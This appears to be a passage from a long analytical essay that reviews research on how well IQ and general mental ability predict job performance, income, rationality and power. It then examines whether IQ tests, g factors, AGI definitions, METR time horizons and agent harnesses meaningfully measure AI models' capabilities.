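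The difference comes from a statistical correction. A company that hires only people with high test scores can't observe how low scorers would have performed. Scores vary less among the people it hires than among all applicants, so they correlate less strongly with performance. This is called range restriction, and researchers correct for it by raising the correlation. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60 percent of that among all applicants. The correction then raises the observed correlation by about two thirds.

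But in about 80 percent of studies, researchers gave the test to people who already worked at the company (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*). The employer had usually chosen them some other way, such as by interview. If interview ratings correlate with test scores at 0.5 or less, hiring on the interview barely narrows the range of test scores, and the correction should be around 10 percent or less. Earlier reviews took the large correction from studies of people hired on the test and applied it to both kinds of study. An observed correlation of 0.25 would become 0.42 with the large correction, but only about 0.28 with the small one.

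Other personnel psychologists object that Sackett and colleagues often make no correction, which must leave some estimates too low, and that the average should take account of how complex the jobs are. These objections are fair. Gottfredson's point that g matters most in complex work suggests that a single figure for all jobs hides large differences between them. But newer data don't support a return to 0.51. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, looked only at studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

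In the 2022 review, structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40) predicted performance better than general mental ability. As in the Tailorshop, knowing about the particular system helps. Job performance is also an odd measure of whether people get what they want, because it is usually a supervisor's rating of how well they serve the employer's aims. Someone who wants an easy life and keeps his job while doing very little is getting what he wants, but his ratings will be poor.

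### Income and wealth

Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2007) combined studies that tested people's intelligence and recorded how they fared years later. Intelligence correlated at about 0.56 with education, a little over 0.4 with occupational status, and only about 0.2 with income, which corresponds to 4 percent of the variance in income. The correlation weakens as the outcome becomes less like a school test. Intelligence predicted success only slightly better than parents' social and economic position or school grades did.

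The link with wealth is weaker still. In *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (2007), the economist Jay Zagorsky analysed a survey that has followed a large group of American baby boomers since their youth. With other characteristics held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with between $234 and $616 more income a year, but he found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth. Financial trouble, such as missed bills and bankruptcy, didn't decline steadily as IQ rose either. This doesn't show that IQ has no effect on wealth, because wealth also depends on inheritance and house prices, and it is so unequal that a few very rich people can hide a modest trend.

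Among the highest earners, a higher income is no longer a sign of greater cognitive ability. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023), Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory test for military service. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

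The Swedish data show that we can't infer exceptional ability from an exceptional salary, but they don't show that extra ability stops raising income. Suppose that every extra IQ point raises a person's income by 1 percent, and that a few people, whatever their IQ, have a stroke of luck that multiplies their income by ten. Nearly everyone at the very top will be one of the lucky ones, so their average IQ will be unremarkable, even though a higher IQ still raises income at every level.

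Income and wealth are fair measures of success only for people who aim for them. A talented mathematician may turn down a job at a hedge fund to work on number theory. If IQ correlated with income at 0.4 in the half of the population that aimed for a high income, and at zero in the other half, the overall correlation would be 0.2, provided both halves had the same average and spread of IQ and of income. A study that scored everyone by income would then understate how much IQ helps people who want money, and it wouldn't measure whether the others got what they wanted.

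### Rational thinking

The psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak have tried to measure rational thinking, which is closer than IQ to what Bostrom means by intelligence. They define rational thinking as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. In their view, IQ tests measure how much mental power people have, but not whether they use it to question their first answer or fairly judge evidence against their own side.

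*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) describes an experiment on bias towards one's own side. American students read about a car that was much more likely than an ordinary family car to kill people in other vehicles. About 78 percent thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51 percent thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests showed about as much of this bias as the others. Across many such experiments, the size of the bias had very little to do with intelligence.

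Other tasks depend more on intelligence. Logical and statistical reasoning problems typically correlate with it at between 0.3 and 0.5. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, West and Toplak combined 20 subtests, and the total correlated with a measure of cognitive ability at about 0.7. This may seem to contradict the lower figures, but a total can correlate far more strongly with IQ than any of its parts do. If 20 subtests each correlate at 0.3 with IQ and at 0.15 with one another, their total correlates with IQ at

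(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 380 × 0.15) = 0.68.

About half of the variance in the total rationality score is then shared with cognitive ability. It is fair to call the two partly separate, although some of the remaining variance is measurement error. Rationality tests also have an answer key based on logic or probability theory, so they measure whether people reason well rather than whether they get what they want.

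There is some evidence that decision-making skill matters separately from IQ. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave adults a set of decision tasks and asked whether they had experienced various outcomes of bad decisions. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer of these outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, though the controls may have been imperfect. Almost nobody aims for such outcomes, so they are a fairer measure than income of whether people get what they aim for.

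### Does power come from intelligence?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel decided that he had really defined power, and he says that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

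If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. In Patel's words, "The physicists are not running the world." He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate, not because he is smarter than everyone else.

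Patel grants that such leaders are competent and clever, and that software could have the same skills and drives. But he claims that training AI on valuable tasks such as coding gives it little of that kind of power. He expects companies run by AI to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single machine to outthink everyone.

He is right that ability and power are different things, which was also Hanson's point about wealth. But the fact that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest is weak evidence about how much intelligence helps. Suppose that in a country of ten million people, IQ and power both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, which is higher than the correlation for most of the outcomes above. The most powerful person will be about 5.2 standard deviations above average in power, but their expected IQ will be only 0.5 × 5.2 = 2.6 standard deviations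 above average, or 139. More than 40,000 people in the country will have a higher IQ than that.

A reader replying to the original post asks whether ten extra IQ points would make Trump better at achieving his goals, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader says intelligence can be an important input even if charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power matter too. People who win elections or take over parties usually started without the authority they gained, and had to work out whom to persuade and how, which is a form of steering. A definition of intelligence based on achieving goals includes this ability, though IQ tests don't measure it directly.

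Patel adds that intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well it does, because clever populations save and cooperate more. The comparison between countries is hard to interpret, because schooling raises scores and the tests may not measure the same thing in every country. The example of Richard Trevithick is still useful. He invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but a country with many people like him built an empire. His case shows that a person's income can be a small part of what their work brings about.

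### Do modest correlations add up?

Defenders of IQ can point out that it helps a little with almost everything. Suppose we score people's success in 20 areas of life, IQ has a correlation of only 0.2 with each score, and nothing else connects the areas. By the same formula as before, the correlation between any two areas is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the correlation between IQ and the total score is 0.67. IQ accounts for 4 percent of the variance in any one area but 45 percent in the total.

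This is a best case for IQ. Family money, health and persistence also help in many areas at once. If they raise the average correlation between areas to 0.2, the correlation between IQ and total success falls to 0.41, and IQ accounts for 17 percent of the variance. People also have limited time, so success in one area often reduces their success in another. Still, looking at one outcome at a time makes a broadly useful ability seem less important than it is.

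Unreliable measures also make IQ seem less important. If chance accounts for half of the variance in how well people run a realistic simulation once, the observed correlation of 0.34 implies a correlation of 0.34 / √0.5 = 0.48 with their average over many runs. The corrected figure is a better estimate of how IQ relates to skill, but the uncorrected one is a better guide to what a clever person will achieve in a single attempt, such as governing a real town, where chance also affects the result. The corrected estimates for job performance already allow for unreliable ratings, so we can't raise them again for the same reason.

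Like g, all of these correlations leave out the capacities that people share. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, but a researcher who studied only humans could find a correlation of zero between IQ and power without learning why humans have that control. Another reply to Patel connects this to cooperation, since one person alone on the savannah isn't very powerful but a large enough group is. The trust and organisation that Patel contrasts with intelligence depend on shared capacities such as language.

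The people in these studies span only a tiny part of the range of mental ability from a mouse to a person, which makes the studies an extreme case of range restriction. Even so, we can't safely correct for that restriction and conclude that the true link between mental ability and power is much stronger than 0.2 or 0.4. The correction assumes that the relationship continues in the same way outside the observed range, and that the same ability varies in the wider group. Neither assumption is safe here, because what separates people from chimpanzees may not be what separates people with an IQ of 130 from people with an IQ of 100.

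## Can IQ tests and a general factor be applied to AI models?

Anyone can give a chatbot the questions from an IQ test and count the right answers. A model that gets as many right as the top 2 percent of people has, in a sense, an IQ of about 130. But people care about IQ mainly because it predicts other things, such as exam results and, less well, performance at work. Researchers found these correlations by studying people, and the correlations carry over to a model only if the test measures the same property in the model as it does in a person.

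### Psychological tests given to models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three psychological tests for large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to predict text. It tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One test was Raven's matrices. In another, the test-taker looks for tokens hidden in boxes and tries not to reopen boxes needlessly. In the third, a card-sorting test, the test-taker must work out the sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

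Each test had text and picture versions. The models generally did better on the text versions, where the best of them matched or beat people. People did better on the picture version of the matrices, solving 81 percent of the puzzles in an earlier study but only about 44 percent when letters and symbols replaced the shapes. Whether models seem more intelligent than people can therefore depend on the format.

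The way of answering also mattered. These are the shares of text puzzles that three of the models and a few people got right:

| Test-taker | Choosing from eight answers | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| People (nine per version) | 43% | 44% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score of these three models in one format and the highest in the other. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on the matrices, because both models used up their output limits when they reasoned at length. An IQ for GPT-5 would be a score for the model in a particular format and with particular settings. Test conditions affect people's scores too, but test makers standardise those conditions.

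The models kept no memory between turns of the box test, so the researchers gave them a full list of earlier moves each time. This removed the part people find hard, which is remembering those moves. Eleven volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the list and 0.98 with it. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even with the list. GPT-5's score on a picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, so much of its trouble was probably in reading the picture, whereas a low score in a person suggests poor memory.

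Matrix puzzles are among the better measures of g in people. Among these models, scores on the picture matrices correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on standard AI tests. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher, but this result is not evidence that matrices measure the same thing in models and people.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing people with models requires measurement invariance, just as comparing two countries does. In the simplest case, a score depends on ability like this:

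score = starting point + slope × ability + luck and skills specific to the test.

The starting point and the slope both have to be the same in the two groups. Suppose people of average ability can define 35 of the 60 words on a vocabulary test, and each extra standard deviation of ability adds eight words. Someone who defines 51 words is probably about two standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 130. A language model might define 59 words because its training text included several dictionaries, and the formula for people would put its IQ at 145. A much weaker model trained on the same dictionaries would get the same score. The slope for models would therefore be close to zero, and the score would be almost useless for estimating any other ability.

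To check for invariance, researchers need scores from many people and many models to see whether one formula fits both. The blogger Cremieux attempted something like this in *Nonhuman Intelligence*, after another writer had ranked models by their scores on matrix puzzles. Cremieux described 26 puzzles in words and gave them to Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, fifty times. A single factor closely fitted the scores of people who had taken the same puzzles, but no factor could be fitted to Claude's scores because Claude gave nearly the same answers every time.

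This result neither confirms nor refutes invariance. A factor can only come from differences between test-takers, so testing one model fifty times can't reveal one, just as testing one person fifty times can't. Comparisons between humans and apes have a similar problem, because adult humans would get nearly everything right on a battery designed for apes, so their scores would barely differ.

Cremieux then compared which puzzles were hard for people and for Claude. Groups of people with different amounts of training found the same puzzles difficult, but Claude's successes and failures were unrelated to theirs. Claude had only a verbal description of the puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. When 36 people recruited online answered the typed questions, their results resembled other people's and correlated at −0.08 with Claude's.

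More capable models may differ less from people in this respect. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of their tasks were hard for people and which were hard for models. The correlation with people was 0.72 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, about as high as the correlation among people. It was near zero or negative for the other eight models. A high correlation is necessary for invariance but doesn't establish it, because the same puzzles can be hard for two groups for different reasons.

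A test can measure something different when the same people retake it. Cremieux cites a study in which students took a medical school admission test twice. Their first scores correlated with intelligence and predicted their grades over three years. Their second scores correlated less with intelligence and much more with memory, and didn't predict the grades. Developers can cause the same change in a model, often by accident, by training it on text that contains the test questions or very similar ones.

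### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The computer scientist François Chollet made a broader objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). According to Krakauer's summary in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), test scores measure skill, and developers can give a system skill with enough training data even if it has no general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it started with and how much experience it needed.

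Two programs could play a new board game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. A test of skill would give them the same score, although the first program is clearly the better learner. Among people, skill is a fair indication of how well someone learns, because nobody has time to play 50 million games. IQ tests rely on this when they use vocabulary to estimate how well someone reasons.

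A language model's experience is harder to count. The card-sorting test, the one on which most models reached the human range, requires a model to learn each new rule from a few rounds of feedback. Models seem to learn quickly if we count only those rounds, but slowly if we also count the vast amount of text they were trained on. Human learning is similarly ambiguous, since people are born with brains that evolution prepared for some kinds of learning.

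Chollet's distinction between skill and efficient learning matters for the argument about AI risk, but skill matters too. A system that needed a billion examples to become persuasive can still persuade people. Efficient learning becomes essential when the system faces a task for which it has no examples, such as responding to an opponent who has changed tactics.

### Do models have a g factor?

Researchers can compare models with one another instead of with people, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, there is a positive manifold, and a general factor follows from it as it does for people.

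Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, mostly of knowledge, reading and mathematics. All the correlations were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people's scores on mental tests. Later studies also found a strong general factor:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
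|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Typical studies of people | | | 40–50% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Krakauer used the first principal component, which also includes some of the variance specific to each test and so gives higher figures. The benchmarks are also less varied than the parts of an IQ test. In Ilić and Gignac's study, some pairs of tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test, and none of the 12 tests measured spatial ability. The tests were also unusually reliable, partly because models don't get tired and can answer hundreds of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than among people.

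Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they don't know whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models learned in training. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier proposed that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) should refer to the positive manifold. That would be consistent with how psychologists use "general intelligence". Oddly, though, a group of weak models could then have AGI but a single machine could not, however capable it was, because correlations between tests are calculated across several test-takers.

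### Where does the models' factor come from?

Models differ from a sample of people in ways that make a general factor almost inevitable. Krakauer points out that companies design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping collections of text, and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks.

Release dates alone can create large correlations between benchmark scores. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, those who run faster also tend to know more words, because older children do better at both. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 percent of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. If nothing else connected the two benchmarks, their correlation would still be √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share of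 variance explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent, so newer models being better at everything doesn't fully explain the factor.

Another common cause is a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, the adjustable values that developers set through training. In Ilić and Gignac's study, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, with the largest gains among small models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), controlling for size lowered the average correlation between 19 reasoning and language tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

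Kearns goes further, arguing that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the factors captured. In a new analysis that included size, two factors replaced it, explaining 41 and 36 percent. But the new analysis also rescaled the scores, so that improving from 89 to 99 percent counted for much more than improving from 50 to 60 percent. Rescaling the scores without including size produced almost the same split, 41 and 37 percent. The split is therefore weak evidence about size, though it shows that the number of large factors can depend on how researchers scale the scores.

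Researchers also have to decide what counts as a separate model, a problem psychologists don't face when they test people. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, many of them slightly altered copies of others, and narrowed them to 591, partly by checking for similar names. They got much the same results from two larger selections.

The factor among models is easier to explain than g. Nobody knows why people's test scores correlate, but when developers train a larger model on more text, most of its scores rise. The factor seems to reflect, at least in part, how much computing power and data went into each model. These inputs are more like a child's age or schooling than a mental ability, although more training may also produce some general ability that raises all the scores.

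#### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He grouped the models by release date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks in each period. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80 percent among seven from the following months. After September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, it explained 64 percent. He suggests that companies had stopped following the same approach and begun to specialise.

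The last figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't test it statistically. When he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 64 percent about one time in 20. With four models, shuffled scores would reach that level far more often, so the figure is compatible with either a strong general factor or none.

The earlier fall could be real, but range restriction could also explain it. Once most models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, and differences that small correlate only weakly with other scores. Krakauer himself notes that such a benchmark is useless for factor analysis. The 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found among 156 models also suggests that the factor has not disappeared.

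Krakauer also claims that progress in one skill comes at the expense of others. When he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, with an average of −0.24. But these negative correlations are mostly a result of the arithmetic. If we subtract a model's overall level from its five scores, what remains must add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even if no skill interfered with another.

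The pattern within those correlations is more informative. Scores on hard science questions grouped with scores on competition mathematics, while scores on school arithmetic grouped with scores on writing code. A psychologist who knew only the human data would probably have expected the two kinds of mathematics to group together.

#### What do benchmarks measure?

A general factor can only be as good as the benchmarks behind it. Kearns asks about their construct validity, or how well they measure what they are said to measure. Users care about a mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether a model can do mathematics. That evidence can mislead them if the questions were in the training text or the official answers are wrong. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can also change a model's score substantially, which shouldn't happen if the score measures arithmetic.

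Kearns hopes that combining many benchmarks will reduce such errors. This works for independent errors, such as wrong answers in one benchmark's key, but not for faults that benchmarks share. If a company has trained its model on questions like those in every popular benchmark, averaging the scores will only give a more precise estimate of how well the company prepared it for tests.

### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

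In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure progress, they adapt the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the standard hierarchy of human mental abilities, into ten domains worth ten points each. A system with 100 points counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
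|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold a short list in mind and update it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remember new experiences later | 0 | 0 |
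| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so its score of 57 points describes the state of AI in 2025. Assessors grade the tasks by hand and, according to the paper, may arrive at different totals.

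The score borrows from IQ tests but has little in common with an IQ. It is the share of listed tasks that a system can do, so it doesn't depend on how well other models or people perform. Many of the tasks are also too easy for an IQ test, since nearly every adult knows what happens to the bottle and can remember yesterday's conversation. The definition therefore mostly covers capacities that people share, which g doesn't measure, and this is its main strength. Under this definition, GPT-5's lack of lasting memory is a serious gap, whereas IQ tests are designed for people who already have such memory.

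The choice of domains is harder to justify. Psychologists derived the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities from how people's scores cluster, and AI models' scores may cluster differently. Based on that theory, Ilić and Gignac expected the tests they gave AI models to form four groups, but beyond the general factor they found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. The ten domains are a sensible checklist of what people can do, but there is no evidence that a machine's abilities divide in the same way.

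#### Does the average hide the gaps?

Adding up the points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, a condition they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He expresses each of the n domain scores s as a percentage and uses a family of averages:

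average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another averages 50 when p is 1, 30 as p approaches 0, and 18 when p is −1. Fourati's measure averages the results over all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 scores 7 percent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 percent.

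Among the stricter averages, those with p of 0 or less become zero if any one score is zero, however good the other nine are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and gets 16 percent for GPT-5 when p is 0. A replacement 1,000 times larger would still be tiny but would double that figure. He also notes that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results of 10 to 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract puzzles. The resemblance is not good evidence for his measure, because a slightly easier set of puzzles would have given a different percentage.

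How much a gap in ability matters depends on the task, so no formula can settle it. A system without lasting memory can translate a letter, but it would be a poor choice to run a company for a year. The weights in any total score have to reflect a judgment about which tasks are important, as they did in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.

It also depends on what help the system has. Models can search the web or reread long records of what has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say these workarounds hide weaknesses and will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Krakauer thinks testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person while forbidding them to write anything down.

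Krakauer's view is better for a question about steering outcomes, provided that the system will have its tools when it acts. For example, someone with a bad memory can still get to meetings by keeping a good diary. The claim that workarounds fail on longer tasks may be right, but researchers can only test it by giving models long tasks.

#### What the definition leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues treat autonomy separately. They define "self-sustaining AI" as a system that can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence, and say that strategically important systems of this sort could arrive before or after AGI. Their ten domains include planning, as part of on-the-spot reasoning, but the examiner supplies the goal. None of the domains tests whether a system will carry out a plan for months, or whether it will pursue anything without being given a task.

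This is a reasonable way to define human-level cognition, and the paper doesn't present its score as a measure of danger. A system that only answers questions could score 100, and one that loses all ten points for hearing could still be excellent at breaking into computer networks.

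## Do AI models with higher test scores achieve more when they act?

Most benchmarks only require answers, but steering outcomes takes many steps, each depending on the results of the last. Newer tests give a model tools, such as a command line, and score what it gets done. Models that answer questions better usually get more done, but the relationship is much weaker among models released around the same time. Results also depend heavily on the software around the model and on what the testers count as success.

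### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

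chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

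Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had one of more than five hours. After correcting a mistake that had inflated some recent figures by up to about a fifth, METR puts Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. That is roughly 200 times GPT-4's horizon, or a doubling every four and a half months.

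By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that the exponential trend continues, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

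The same update found much weaker performance on tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

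Horizons also shrink quickly if we need the model to be reliable. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours at an 80 percent success rate. If its 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, b in the formula is 1, and the model should succeed at 94 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 64-hour ones. The 99 percent horizon matters for plans in which a single mistake is fatal. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it accurately would need many more very short tasks, but extrapolating from the formula gives tasks that take a person less than ten minutes.

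### Do test scores predict time horizons?

Across generations, AI models with higher test scores do achieve more when they act. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, reports that among the models METR has tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with about every five extra points on the ECI. A model 20 points ahead of another should therefore be able to finish tasks about 16 times as long.

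This rule doesn't quite compare answering with acting, because some of the 39 benchmarks already require models to act. Release dates also inflate the relationship, as they inflate the general factor among models.

Comparing models from about the same time removes much of this effect. In the summer of 2025, a forum user, tdko, noted METR's finding that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a time horizon of only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. This surprised tdko, who thought Gemini was otherwise a very good model.

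Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, looks for such differences in the benchmark scores of many models. The first principal component accounts for about half the variance in the scores, and its main weights are all positive and fairly similar. The largest is 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software, has a weight of 0.23. So models that are better at answering questions also tend to be better at getting work done.

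The second component is the weighted total that captures the most of the remaining variance. It separates office work, computer use and a factory-building game from vision and advanced mathematics:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer | 0.35 |
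| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this pattern arose because Anthropic, Claude's developer, chose to concentrate on coding and other work with tools.

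The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which could make families of models look more distinct than they are. A model can also score low on the component and still be good at acting. GPT-5 had the lowest score, yet METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, compared with 80 minutes for Claude Opus 4. The component measures a model's relative strengths after removing its overall level, so GPT-5 could score low partly because it was so good at mathematics.

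Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the benchmarks, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers raise all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent explanation is right, a good exam score is evidence of a model's ability to act well only if its developer also trains it to act.

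Test scores and horizons can rise together over the years even if, at any one date, the model with the higher score doesn't always have the longer horizon. By Naam's rule, a lead of two points on the index should make a model's horizon about 1.3 times as long. The horizons of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 differed by a factor of 2.3, so ordinary differences in training can easily hide the effect of a two-point lead. Over three years, the expected increase in horizon is far larger than such differences. Test scores are therefore a good guide to what the next few generations of models will be able to do, but not to which current model will do best at a particular job.

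### What the harness adds

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, shows how much a harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. This is closer to steering than solving a matrix puzzle is, although the designers still set the goal. People can solve all of the games.

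ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day of the model's release in September 2026, gives results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
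|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper.

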